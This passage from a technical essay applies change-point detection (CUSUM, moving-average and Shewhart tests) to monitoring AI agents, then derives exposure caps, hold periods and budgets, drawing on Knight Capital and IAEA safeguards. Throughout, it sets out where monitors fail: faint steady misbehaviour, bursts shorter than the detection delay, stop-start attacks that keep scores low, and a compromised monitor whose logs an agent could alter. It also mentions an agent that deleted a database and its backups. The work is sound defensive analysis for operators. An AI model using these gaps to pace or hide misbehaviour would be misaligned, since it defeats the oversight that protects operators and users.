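| $1,000 × μ² | $15,000 | 1.6 times |
| $1,000 × μ | $77,000 | 10 times |
| $1,000 × √μ | $564,000 | 32 times |
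| $1,000 at any μ | $10 million | 100 times |

In the first row, the most noticeable misbehaviour does the most harm, so slow misbehaviour is no special danger. The last two rows are closer to the truth if the damage depends on which records an agent copies rather than how many.

The $10 million in the last row is the limiting case, where harm has no effect on the scores. For example, a monitor that checks for unusual commands may give an ordinary score to a payment sent to the wrong account. The only alarms are then false alarms that happen to occur while the agent is misbehaving. Even $10 million is optimistic, because it depends on the person who responds to the first such alarm finding the problem, even though nothing in the scores points to it.

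No threshold helps in this case, so the operator needs other evidence, such as a check of payments against invoices. If an audit every 1,000 actions always found the problem, the average delay would be about 500 actions and the average harm about $500,000, whatever the scores were.

### A monitor set for the wrong change

The first table also flattered the monitor by giving it a CUSUM set for the true μ in every row. A real operator chooses one setting in advance. Wu and Yang (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models*, show that a wrong choice leaves the guarantee on false alarms intact but slows detection. The average evidence per harmful action falls by the divergence between the true behaviour and the assumed one. For normal scores and a CUSUM set for a shift of m, what remains is

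average evidence per harmful action = m × (μ − m/2)

With m = 1, this is positive only if μ is above 0.5. At μ = 0.1, the sum tends to fall while the agent misbehaves, so only a chance run of high scores can trigger the alarm.

An approximation by David Siegmund gives the delay in such cases. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use it in the form

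detection delay = ( e^(−2db) + 2db − 1 ) / 2d²

where d is μ − m/2 and b is the threshold, measured in units of the score, plus 1.166. For the running example b is 8.52. A CUSUM set for μ = 1 then takes about 2,820 actions to detect a shift of 0.1, compared with 605 for one set correctly, and the harm rises from $60,500 to $282,000. The worst steady rate is near μ = 0.08 and costs about $289,000.

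Making false alarms 100 times rarer raises that worst case to about $16.7 million, or 58 times as much. With a fixed setting, the loss grows almost in proportion to γ, much faster than √γ. *On Robustness of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure for Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2015) reports a related pattern for that detector, in which small errors in the assumed shift worsen performance by only a few per cent but matter more as false alarms become rarer.

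The obvious way to catch low-level misbehaviour sooner is to set the monitor for a fainter change. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (Unnikrishnan, Veeravalli and Meyn, 2009) supports this by showing that, under certain conditions, a family of possible changes has a least favourable member, and a detector designed for that member has the shortest worst-case delay over the family. In practice people often design for the smallest change they care about, though *Nearly second-order asymptotic optimality of sequential change-point detection with one-sample updates* (2017) notes that "smallest" is hard to define when a monitor follows several scores at once.

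An operator who wants to limit harm rather than delay can tune the CUSUM to the most harmful rate, μ = 0.034. By Siegmund's formula, no steady rate then costs more than about $77,000. But a loud incident costs $65,000 instead of $15,000, because this CUSUM gives little weight to any single high score.

Running two CUSUMs avoids most of that penalty. Suppose one is set for μ = 1 and the other for the worst steady rate. If each gives a false alarm every 20,000 actions, together they still give about one every 10,000. A loud incident then costs about $16,000, and no steady rate costs more than about $109,000. This seems worthwhile for an operator who doesn't know which kind to expect.

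The generalised likelihood ratio takes the same idea further by estimating the shift from the scores. According to *Quickest Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams Using the James-Stein Estimator* (2024), its delay matches that of a correctly set CUSUM to a first approximation, for every size of change. This result assumes that the size of the change stays fixed as γ grows, so it doesn't cover changes that shrink.

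The figures above are for an agent that misbehaves at a steady rate. Other patterns could cause more harm, so these figures are a lower bound on the worst case. *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes* (2023) extends the worst-case approach to new behaviour that is unknown and varies over time. Misbehaviour that stops and starts again needs a separate calculation.

### Several monitors, one of them compromised

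Better scores reduce the worst case. If N monitors give independent scores that all shift by μ, adding up their evidence multiplies the information rate by N and divides the worst-case harm by √N. Four monitors would cut the worst-case harm from $77,000 to about $38,000. Monitors that read the same log will make many of the same mistakes, so the actual reduction would be smaller.

Adding up the evidence also means trusting every monitor. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (Bayraktar and Lai, 2013) considers sensors that report to a control centre when an adversary may control one of the sensors and send anything through it. For an AI agent, the sensors could be separate monitors of its commands, its network traffic and its files. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a server in June 2026, and an agent with that access might be able to alter the logs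 that one of these monitors reads.

Bayraktar and Lai prove that a single compromised sensor can make the delay of an ordinary pooled CUSUM grow in proportion to γ. If one sensor constantly reports trouble, the operator has to set a very high threshold to keep false alarms rare, and a real change then takes a long time to reach it. Their formulas imply that the delay is always more than a third of γ.

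Their remedy is to run a separate CUSUM on each sensor and act only when a second sensor raises an alarm. One bad sensor can't trigger action alone, and its silence can't prevent action if at least two honest sensors detect the change. The delay is again logarithmic, but there is a tradeoff. The table shows the results of their formulas for nine sensors, μ = 1 and γ = 10,000.

| Rule | Detection delay (actions) |
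|---|---|
| Pooled CUSUM, all sensors honest | about 2 |
| Pooled CUSUM, one sensor compromised | at least 3,600 |
| Second alarm from nine separate CUSUMs | at most about 38 |
| Second alarm from three groups of three sensors | at most about 12 |

The group version is faster because each group pools its evidence before deciding. It needs the full scores from every sensor, whereas the simpler version needs only a yes or no from each. Both need at least three sensors, because with two, a compromised sensor could block the second alarm forever.

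*Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection* (Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai, 2016) extends the rule to M compromised sensors by waiting for alarm number M + 1. It also studies a rule that ignores the M highest sums and adds up the rest. With nine sensors, one compromised and the other eight all affected by the change, that rule is about seven times as fast as waiting for the second alarm when false alarms are very rare. With only three sensors, waiting for the second alarm is better.

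*Asymptotic Optimality in Byzantine Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (Huang, Huang and Lin, 2019) later proved a matching lower limit on the delay and showed that one-bit reports are enough to reach it when false alarms are rare.

The condition most likely to fail for AI agents is that more than M honest sensors must see the change. Operators tend to build specialised monitors, so a data theft might show up only in the network traffic. A rule that requires a second alarm could then miss the theft even though one monitor had detected it. Before adopting such a rule, an operator should check that at least two trustworthy monitors would react to each kind of misbehaviour.

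## Bursts shorter than the detection delay

In a *burst*, the agent stops misbehaving before the alarm would normally sound. Often no alarm comes, so there is no delay to measure, and the average delay of 15 actions in the running example doesn't apply. The operator instead needs to know the chance that the monitor catches a burst of a given length.

### A deadline instead of an average

*Transient change detection* is the branch of the theory that deals with changes that end. Guépié, Fillatre and Nikiforov set out its usual goal in *Sequential Detection of Transient Changes* (2012). They count an alarm that comes after the change has ended as a miss. The best monitor is then the one with the highest value of

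P(alarm within L actions of onset, given no alarm before onset)

at the worst possible onset, among monitors whose chance of a false alarm in any stretch of m actions is at most α.

For CUSUM, this limit on false alarms converts easily to a spacing between them, γ, of about m/α. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm in any ten actions means about one false alarm every 10,000 actions. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky, 2022) shows that the conversion can fail for other detectors. A monitor that always raised a false alarm after exactly 10,000 actions would have a spacing of 10,000, but a false alarm would be certain in the ten actions leading up to that point.

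In some fields a safety standard sets the deadline L. In satellite navigation, L is how soon a receiver must warn its user of a fault. Egea-Roca, Seco-Granados and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection Applied to GNSS*, treat a fault shorter than L as less dangerous because it has little effect on the system. The operator of an AI agent can't assume that a short burst of misbehaviour has little effect, since an agent can copy a file of passwords in a few actions.

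An alarm can still help after the change has ended. Sokolov and colleagues give air pollution and water contamination as examples, and say that average delay may remain a reasonable measure in such cases. A stolen password that the operator can still cancel is a similar case.

### The moving average test

Guépié, Fillatre and Nikiforov (2017), in *Detecting a Suddenly Arriving Dynamic Profile of Finite Duration*, adjusted a CUSUM-type test to miss as few short changes as possible. The resulting *finite moving average test* adds up the evidence from the last L actions and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. It doesn't reset the total to zero, but drops each piece of evidence after L actions.

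With normal scores, the monitor can add up the scores themselves. The sum of L scores from a well-behaved agent has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √L. If the operator accepts a false-alarm probability of 1 in 10,000 each time the monitor checks the window, the threshold is 3.72 × √L. When the window exactly covers a burst of L harmful actions, the sum averages μL, so

chance of detection ≈ Φ(μ√L − 3.72)

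where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Egea-Roca, Guépié and colleagues (2022), in *Two Strategies in Transient Change Detection*, give the general form of this result. It slightly understates the chance of detection, because a run of high scores can push the sum over the threshold before the burst has filled the window.

The table shows the result for μ = 1, with a window that matches the burst in every row.

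| Length of burst (actions) | Chance of detection | Harm by the end of the burst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | $1,000 |
| 5 | 7% | $5,000 |
| 10 | 29% | $10,000 |
| 15 | 56% | $15,000 |
| 25 | 90% | $25,000 |

The monitor catches a burst as long as the average delay only a little more than half the time.

To find the shortest burst that the monitor catches nine times in ten, the operator can solve the formula for L. Since Φ(1.28) = 0.9, μ√L has to be 1.28 above 3.72, which gives

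L = (3.72 + 1.28)² / μ² = 25/μ²

or 25 actions at μ = 1. The false-alarm limit has little effect on this length. Allowing ten times as many false alarms shortens it to 20 actions, and allowing a tenth as many lengthens it to 31. A better score helps much more, because doubling μ cuts the length to seven actions. To catch five-action bursts nine times in ten, the monitor would need μ = 2.24, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.94.

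The agent finishes a 25-action burst in 36 minutes. If people take an hour to respond, the harm is complete before they can act, even if the alarm sounds at the first harmful action. An automatic pause could block any actions left after the alarm, but most of the burst is over before the monitor has enough evidence to sound it. The alarm mainly helps people repair the damage and prevent the next burst.

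#### When the window is a single action

With L = 1, the moving average test becomes the *Shewhart test*, which compares each score with a threshold and ignores earlier ones. *Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test* (Moustakides, 2014) proves that, for a given false-alarm spacing γ, no other rule has a higher worst-case chance of detecting a change on the first changed observation. The operator sets the threshold so that a good action exceeds it with probability 1/γ.

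The monitor in the first section, which judges each action on its own, is a Shewhart test and catches about one harmful action in 300. No other use of the same scores can improve on that figure, so the operator would need a much better score. Catching nine in ten harmful actions immediately would take a shift of μ = 5. In one of Moustakides's examples, with a shift of 6.18 and one false alarm per 1,000 observations, the average delay is at most 1.001 observations, so detection is almost always immediate. Few monitors of AI agents are likely to separate good and bad actions that well.

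Nobody had found an exactly optimal test for a fixed deadline of two or more actions when Egea-Roca and colleagues wrote their 2022 paper. They treat the moving average test as the best sequential method available.

### Bursts of unknown length

The calculation above assumed that the monitor's window was exactly the right length, but a real operator has to choose the length without knowing how long the bursts will be. Too long a window dilutes the burst with harmless actions, and too short a window leaves out some of the evidence. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) notes this sensitivity to window length, along with the memory needed to store the recent scores or the computation needed to recalculate the sum.

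Sokolov and colleagues compared several tests on bursts of five to ten actions, with the same shift as in the running example, from 0 to 1. One of the tests, *window-limited CUSUM*, searches only the last ten actions for the best starting point. The table shows each test's false-alarm probability, converted to a spacing between false alarms, and how often, in the worst case, the test caught the burst before it ended.

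| False-alarm spacing γ | CUSUM | Window-limited CUSUM | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 40% | 38% |
| 10,000 | 13% | 17% | 16% |
| 100,000 | 3% | 6% | 5% |

The choice of test matters less than the false-alarm spacing. Raising the spacing from 10,000 to 100,000 actions adds fewer than five actions to the delay when misbehaviour continues until the alarm, but it makes CUSUM miss about three quarters of the short bursts it would otherwise detect. The advice on thresholds therefore changes for an operator who expects short bursts.

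Sokolov and colleagues recommend setting the moving average window to the length of the shortest burst the operator expects, and the limited CUSUM's window to the length of the longest. Another option is to run two moving averages side by side, which covers both short and long bursts with what seems a small loss in detection. If windows of 5 and 25 actions each use half of the false-alarm allowance, the chance of catching a five-action burst falls from 7% to about 5%, and the chance of catching a 25-action burst from 90% to about 87%.

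*Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (Tartakovsky, Berenkov and colleagues, 2021) proved that if a burst is equally likely to end after each action, however long it has lasted, the best test is CUSUM with a small constant subtracted from the evidence of every action. For bursts that last ten actions on average, the constant is 0.105. The subtraction gives old evidence less weight, because an old burst has probably ended. Poor's rule for compounding harm adds a constant instead, because old misbehaviour does more harm in that setting.

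In practice, the optimal test is barely better than ordinary CUSUM. For a shift of 2 and an average burst of ten actions, it caught 61.8% of bursts and ordinary CUSUM caught 61.2%. In a similar comparison, a moving average with a ten-action window caught only about 50%, because burst lengths varied so much. When every burst was as long as the window, the moving average did better than the modified CUSUM. At a shift of 1.2, for example, it caught 55% of ten-action bursts and the modified CUSUM caught 47%.

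With the moving average, the operator also doesn't have to guess the size of the shift. When Tartakovsky and colleagues designed both tests for a shift of 2 but simulated a shift of 1, the moving average caught 25% of the bursts and the modified CUSUM caught 17%. They then used the moving average to find faint satellite streaks in telescope images, where the brightness and position are unknown. *Sequential detection of an unknown transient change profile* (2025) extends the test to changes whose shape over time is also unknown.

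#### Checking in batches

Many monitors receive their logs in batches. If each batch is tested separately, a burst that straddles two batches leaves only part of its evidence in each. Egea-Roca and colleagues (2022) found that when false alarms are rare, the best batch size is about half the deadline, so that at least one batch falls entirely within the burst. Even with that batch size, a moving window collects about twice as much evidence.

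For a 25-action burst in the running example, the best batch size is 13 actions. With the same rate of false alarms per action, the worst-case chance of catching the burst in time is about 72%, compared with 90% for the moving window. An operator whose logs arrive in batches can avoid most of this loss by carrying the last 24 scores over to the next batch.

### Many small bursts

When misbehaviour comes in bursts, CUSUM's reset to zero erases the evidence of earlier bursts. Each good action after a burst lowers the sum, and after a long enough quiet spell the sum is back at zero when the next burst starts. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang, 2018) describes this weakness in power-grid monitoring, where an attacker could interrupt an attack to keep the sum low.

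They add two tests to their CUSUM and raise an alarm when any of the three is triggered. One is a Shewhart test, which looks for a spike in a single step. The other compares the spread of the last 80 measurements with the spread expected in normal operation. This test makes no assumption about what an attack looks like, so it can also detect persistent attacks too faint for CUSUM.

In the simulations of intermittent attacks, CUSUM combined with the extra tests missed far fewer attacks than CUSUM alone when false alarms had to be rare. When frequent false alarms were acceptable, the two did about equally well. Each extra test adds its own false alarms, so the operator has to raise the thresholds to keep the total the same, and the combination was slightly slower to detect ordinary persistent attacks.

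#### A long window

The simplest way to combine the evidence from many small bursts is to add up all the scores over a long period. Suppose the operator in the running example totals each day's 1,000 scores. On a good day the total has a standard deviation of √1,000, or about 32. A threshold 1.28 standard deviations above normal gives a false alarm on one good day in ten, the same rate as before.

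Suppose the agent has 20 bursts of five actions in one day and does $100,000 of harm. The daily total rises by 100 on average, and the daily check detects the rise 97% of the time. A five-action window has a 7% chance of catching each burst and about a 76% chance of catching at least one of the 20. The daily check works equally well however the 100 harmful actions are spread over the day, because their order doesn't affect the total.

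A single five-action burst barely changes the total. The check would raise an alarm on 13% of days with one such burst, compared with 10% of days with none. There must be about 81 harmful actions in a day for the check to catch the misbehaviour nine times in ten. A weekly total with one false alarm every ten weeks can detect a lower rate, about 31 harmful actions a day, but by then the agent has done $214,000 of harm. As with steady faint misbehaviour, totalling over a longer period detects less frequent harm, but only after more of it has accumulated.

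The daily total should therefore run alongside the CUSUM rather than replace it. If each gives a false alarm every 20 days, the two together still give one every 10 days. The daily total then catches the 20 bursts 94% of the time, and the CUSUM's delay grows by only 1.4 actions.

The threshold should be set from the totals of real good days, because the √1,000 figure assumes independent scores. If each score carries over half of the previous score's deviation, the standard deviation of the daily total is about 1.7 times as large. A threshold that assumes independence would then raise a false alarm on more than one good day in five.

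#### A tally that never resets

A tally that runs for the agent's whole life includes every burst, but it also accumulates noise. After a year, the running example has 365,000 scores, and their sum has a standard deviation of about 600 from chance alone. A threshold with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm at that point would be about 2,250, so the agent could do more than $2 million of harm before the sum reached it.

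Errors in the baseline are even more troublesome. If good actions score 0.01 on average instead of 0, the tally gains 3,650 in a year and raises a false alarm. An operator could recalibrate the baseline regularly, but the new baseline might then include the harm that the tally was meant to record. Kurt and colleagues included a running sum that never resets among their comparisons, and their own methods clearly outperformed it on a persistent attack with false data.

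Tallies work much better with exact counts than with suspicion scores. An agent that writes reports may have no reason to read stored passwords, so its normal count is zero, and a second or third read stands out no matter how long after the first it happens. The same applies to money spent or customer records copied, if the operator knows how much the job requires. False alarms then come mainly from legitimate changes in the work, which a person can usually check quickly.

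#### Reviewing the full record later

A later review can search the whole record, but it won't find a burst that the live monitor missed if it runs the same CUSUM over the same scores with the same threshold. Sokolov and colleagues show that this is because the likelihood test for a burst with an unknown start and end uses the highest value the CUSUM has reached so far, so it crosses the threshold at the same action as the live monitor.

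A long record also offers more chances for a coincidence. According to *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025), the probability of a false alarm anywhere in a record of n actions is at most

e^(−h) × (n + 1)

where h is the threshold. To keep this below 10% for a month of 30,000 actions, the operator needs h = 12.6. That gives at most one false finding every ten months on average, but at μ = 1 a burst has to last about 42 actions for the review to find it nine times in ten.

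The review becomes worthwhile when it uses better evidence than the live monitor did. A slower and more expensive model can reread each action with its full context, and people can compare the log with invoices, missing files or complaints. If the better evidence doubles the shift to μ = 2, the monthly review finds nine in ten bursts of 11 actions at the same threshold.

The review can also estimate when the burst ended. In *Detection and Estimation of Multiple Transient Changes* (2021), the highest point of the CUSUM path marks the most likely end, and the last zero before it marks the start, as in live monitoring.

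Under a monthly review, the average burst is 15 days old when the review begins. That may be soon enough to cancel a stolen password or correct a payment, and the review can also prevent further bursts. The operator should keep the raw actions as well as the scores, so that a better model can rescore the actions later.

### One decisive act

Longer memory helps when there are many bursts that each do little harm, but it can't help when one action does all the damage. At PocketOS, for example, a single request deleted the database and its backups. A change detector compares behaviour before and after a change, and in this case there was only one harmful action to compare.

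With a good enough score, the Shewhart test could detect the destructive request at once, but it would still have to run before the request takes effect to prevent the harm.

With the scores in the running example, even blocking suspicious actions before they run would prevent very little harm. In the earlier example of an agent that might wipe a database, a Shewhart test used this way would stop one deletion in 300 and cut the expected loss of $180,000 a year by about $600. The operator needs a rule for deletions that doesn't depend on the score, such as a limit on what the agent can delete without approval.

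Sometimes detectable misbehaviour precedes the decisive act. For example, an agent might search for credentials or test its access for an hour before it deletes anything. The onset is then the start of that activity, and CUSUM or a moving average may detect it before the deletion. Operators shouldn't count on such a warning, because an agent may come across a powerful credential during ordinary work and use it immediately, as PocketOS shows.

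An operator can separate the two cases by asking how much harm the agent could do in one undetected burst. If the answer is a few thousand dollars, a daily total and a later review are probably enough to keep repeated bursts from adding up. If it's the whole customer database, the operator has to limit the harm in advance with exposure caps and hold periods.

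## Setting deployment limits from the total lag

An operator can use the total lag to set limits when misbehaviour shows up clearly in the monitor's scores and continues until someone stops it. Single destructive acts and misbehaviour that barely shows in the scores need limits that work without an alarm.

### From a tolerable loss to a cap

An *exposure cap* limits what an agent can do per action, per hour or in total, whether or not an alarm sounds. To set a cap per action, the operator decides on the largest acceptable loss from one incident and divides it by the number of actions the agent could take before someone stops it:

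cap per action = tolerable loss / (detection delay + response time)

with the delay and the response time both measured in actions. The average delay is too low for this purpose, because in the running example about four incidents in ten have a delay longer than the average of 15 actions. The 95th percentile, which only one incident in twenty exceeds, is about 28 actions for the continuous version of the example, and rounding it up to 30 leaves a small margin. A one-hour response adds 42 actions. With a tolerable loss of $20,000, the cap is then

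$20,000 / (30 + 42) ≈ $280 per action

If the agent stops automatically when the alarm sounds, the cap rises to $20,000/30, or about $670. To stay within the budget in 99 incidents out of 100, an operator has to plan for a delay of 38 actions, which lowers the two caps to about $250 and $530.

Response times also vary, often more than detection delays do. The team in the earlier example stops an agent within 20 minutes in working hours and within eight hours at other times. The 95th percentile of its total lag is about 360 actions, almost all of it response time, so the cap per action falls to about $55. With an automatic stop, the cap for the same agent would be twelve times as high.

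The cap applies to the most harm an action could do, which is easy to state for a refund but hard to state for an action involving a private file. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes scoring actions such as account suspensions and data sharing on a severity scale that the institution defines, and putting them under the same cap as payments. It also recommends that the team building the agent not set the cap alone.

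### How a cap can delay detection

The formula assumes that the cap leaves the detection delay unchanged. In the running example, the cap would lengthen the delay, because harm per action and the shift in the scores are both proportional to μ. If a $280 cap also reduces the shift to 0.28, a CUSUM set for a shift of 1 takes about 390 actions to raise the alarm. The agent does about $109,000 of harm in that time, nearly twice the $57,000 an average incident costs with no cap and a one-hour response. Even a CUSUM set for the smaller shift would take about 127 actions and allow $36,000 of harm.

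This depends on what the monitor scores. A monitor that reacts to the kind of action, such as a payment to an unknown account, will react as strongly to a small payment as to a large one, but a monitor that reacts to the amount will not. The operator can avoid much of the problem by scoring what the agent attempted as well as what the cap allowed. An agent that tries to pay $1,000 and is refused gives as much evidence as one that succeeds. Scoring attempts doesn't help if the agent learns the limit and splits the payment into four.

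A cap of $280 per action also wouldn't prevent the most harmful steady rate, which is only $34 per action. To keep the average loss below $20,000 at every steady rate, the cap would have to be about $2 per action. A limit on the total would restrict most work much less.

### What each instrument bounds

| Instrument | What it bounds | Needs an alarm? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on value per action | Harm from each action | Yes, to end the incident | Many small actions add up |
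| Cap on actions per hour | Harm during the response | Yes | Detection takes just as many actions |
| Total budget that needs renewal | Harm between renewals | No | A careless renewal restarts the harm |
| Hold period | Harm from actions still waiting | Yes, before the hold ends | Useless if nobody notices in time |
| Approval before irreversible acts | Harm from those acts | No | Reviewers make mistakes and take time |
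| Staged release | Number of agents or users exposed | Yes, before the next stage | The fault may not appear in the early stages |

#### Slowing the agent down

CUSUM counts actions, not minutes, so slowing the agent down doesn't change the harm done before the alarm. The next table shows the effect of slowing the agent down in the running example when the response still takes an hour.

| Actions per day | Time to detect | Harm before the alarm | Harm during the response |
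|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22 minutes | $15,000 | $41,700 |
| 500 | 43 minutes | $15,000 | $20,800 |
| 100 | 3.6 hours | $15,000 | $4,200 |

A speed limit therefore works well against a slow response but doesn't compensate for a weak monitor. If each action loses $1,000, no speed limit can keep the loss under $20,000 in 95% of incidents, because the roughly 28 actions needed for detection already cost more than that. A speed limit can even increase harm that grows by the hour, such as the cost of an outage, because it delays the alarm.

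#### Budgets that need renewal

A total budget limits the loss even if the monitor never raises an alarm. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), which is about military AI agents, applies this idea to irreversible acts. Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible, such as reading a database) to 1 (impossible to undo). When the running total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must pause until a person re-authorises it.

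Legitimate work uses up the budget too. Suppose the actions in the running example are worth an average of $50 each. A $20,000 budget then lasts 400 actions, or just under ten hours, and someone has to renew it two or three times a day. If that person notices misbehaviour at half of these renewals, the expected loss can reach $40,000 instead of $20,000. A budget that renews automatically every morning is weaker still, because an agent that stays just below the limit can keep doing harm indefinitely.

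*Agent Contracts* (2026) points out that the number of tokens a model uses is known only after a call has finished, so a spending limit can stop the next call but not the one that breaks the limit. Limiting the length of each call keeps the overshoot small. The amount of a payment is known in advance, so the software can refuse any payment that would exceed the budget.

#### Hold periods

A *hold period* is a wait between the agent's decision and its irreversible effect, during which the operator can cancel the action. If the hold is longer than the total lag, the operator can cancel everything the agent has done since onset. In the running example, 30 actions take 43 minutes and the response takes another hour, so the hold has to be at least an hour and 43 minutes. A two-hour hold would be too short in about one incident in 200.

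A shorter hold still helps. With a one-hour hold and a one-hour response, the average loss is $15,000, the same as with an automatic stop, because the operator can cancel every action the agent took during the response. The hold has to delay the effect of an action as well as the record of it, which is possible for a bank payment but not for a secret that the agent has already read.

Holds also depend on somebody noticing the problem. A monitor that catches one destructive action in 300 will still miss nearly all of them during a two-hour hold. A hold works better if the software notifies the owner of the data, who may recognise at once that a deletion is a mistake.

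#### Approval and staged release

Requiring approval suits decisive acts that a change detector can't catch. The agent in the earlier example has a one-in-a-million chance per action of wiping a $500,000 database, which causes an expected loss of $500 a day. If each approval costs $10 of a reviewer's time, requiring approval for deletions saves money as long as the agent makes fewer than 50 a day and reviewers catch the bad ones.

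*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes a substitute for each risky action that isn't allowed to run. The software records a proposed deletion without carrying it out, turns an edit into a preview of the changes, and turns a large payment into a draft for a person to sign. The agent can often continue with other work in the meantime. Reading data counts against a separate read budget instead of the main one, so an operator worried about data theft would have to enforce the read budget just as strictly.

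In a staged release, the operator starts with a few agents, or with low caps, and raises the limits as evidence of good behaviour accumulates. Each stage has to last longer than the lag for the kind of misbehaviour the operator worries about. In the running example, a one-day stage is ample for loud misbehaviour but too short for the slow kind.

### Ten copies that go wrong together

Operators often run many copies of one agent, and the copies have the same faults. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* warns that if a vendor's model update changes one agent's behaviour, it will probably change the behaviour of every agent built on that model at the same time.

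Suppose ten copies of the agent in the running example start misbehaving at the same time, and the operator still tolerates one false alarm every ten days in total. A monitor that pools their scores receives evidence ten times as fast. To raise an alarm, it needs about 20 harmful actions from the group, compared with 15 from a single agent. It collects them in under three minutes, so the harm before the alarm is about $20,000. If each agent had a separate monitor that could stop only that agent, and the total number of false alarms stayed the same, the harm before the alarms would be about $196,000.

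Pooled monitoring can't reduce the harm done during the response, which takes just as long as before, with all ten copies active. In one hour they take 417 actions and do $417,000 of harm, ten times as much as a single agent.

| | One agent | Ten agents, pooled monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harm before the alarm | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Harm during a one-hour response | $42,000 | $417,000 |
| Cap per action for a $20,000 loss | $280 | $44 |
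| Same cap with an automatic stop | $670 | $570 |

An automatic stop lets the operator run ten copies under almost the same cap as one, but without the stop the cap falls by more than four fifths. A hold period also works well for a group because it covers a length of time, not a number of actions, so the two-hour hold from the single-agent example would still be long enough.

The estimate of $20,000 in harm before the alarm is probably too low, because copies that read the same web page or run into the same software error will produce similar scores.

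A total budget has to cover the whole group of copies, since ten separate budgets of $20,000 add up to $200,000. The software also has to handle simultaneous requests. If ten copies each request $5,000 when only $5,000 is left, and the software checks all the requests before recording any of them, it will approve $50,000. *AESP* (2026), a design for agents' payments, prevents this by checking and reserving the amount in one step that no other request can interrupt. However, one copy can use up a shared budget and stop the others. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) mentions one student who accidentally spent an entire course's token allowance.

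### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Stock markets had to deal with fast, faulty software long before AI agents existed. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US market regulator, the SEC, describes a software fault at the broker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers, but a technician missed the eighth, where an old function kept sending orders without checking whether the market had already filled them. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight eventually lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the fault.

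Knight's main problem was responding to the error, not detecting it. Its systems had sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error before the market opened, though nobody had designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening, but they had no guidance on when to disconnect the system, so the technology team tried to repair it while it was still trading. One repair removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which allowed the same fault to start there.

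Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unexplained trades, but had not connected it to the system that sent the orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both purchases and short sales. If those positions had built up at an even pace in that account, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Losses came to about 7% of the positions, so an automatic stop at the limit might have kept the loss to about $140,000, plus the cost of orders already sent. Knight's position limits for its trading groups also did not count outstanding orders, so even an automatic version would have reacted late.

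Staging the release didn't help Knight either. The company installed the software over several days from 27 July, but the faulty function ran only when a new type of order arrived on 1 August. A staged release of AI agents has the same weakness if the first stage leaves out the work that triggers the fault.

The SEC had adopted a rule to prevent this kind of loss in 2010. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to reject orders that would take a customer or the firm over a pre-set credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders that are too large or oddly priced, either singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these financial checks. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

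The rule supports limits that act before an order reaches the market, but it doesn't derive their size from the lag. SEC staff guidance from 2014, as summarised on Mondaq, leaves the amounts to each broker's "reasonable business judgment", which can produce limits too loose to matter. *Market Access Rule*, from the US brokers' self-regulator FINRA, lists mistakes such as thresholds that don't suit the firm's business, a lack of procedures to make sure that temporary increases end, and separate controls that nobody considers together. An operator of AI agents could easily make the same mistakes, for instance by raising a cap for one urgent job and forgetting to lower it.

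### Deadlines in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) comes closer to deriving a limit from the lag. Its inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories into weapons. The agency estimates the *conversion time*, which is how long a country would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb. Its 2001 safeguards glossary says the time to detect a diversion should roughly match the conversion time, and sets goals for detection times.

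| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Their unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These goals apply to countries where the agency hasn't concluded that there is no undeclared material or activity. Where it has, it may accept longer detection times, which resembles giving an agent more freedom after a period of good behaviour.

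For an AI agent, the equivalent of the conversion time is the time between the first detectable misbehaviour and the first harm that nobody can undo. The requirement is then

detection delay + response time < time until irreversible harm

After an agent steals a password, the time available for detection and response is the time before the agent uses it. That could be an hour if the agent has to find a use for the password, or almost nothing if it uses the password at once. A hold period artificially lengthens this time.

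Cochran (2005) points out in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that the first row of the table fails this test. A country could make the parts of a bomb in 7 to 10 days, so a one-month goal allows detection weeks too late. Cochran also argues that even 7 to 10 days is far too short for diplomatic pressure to work, or for the agency's staff to report to its board and the board to report to the UN Security Council. If the detection goal matches the conversion time, even a perfect detector leaves no time to respond.

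The 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary also distinguishes *abrupt diversion*, the removal of enough material for a bomb in a single action, from *protracted diversion*, the removal of the same amount in many small portions over an accounting period. The *timeliness component* of the agency's inspection goal covers abrupt diversion and relies on periodic checks. The *quantity component* covers everything missing over the whole period, so inspectors can find small removals by comparing records with the material actually present. The operator of an AI agent gets the same combination by running a CUSUM alongside regular counts of money, files or records.

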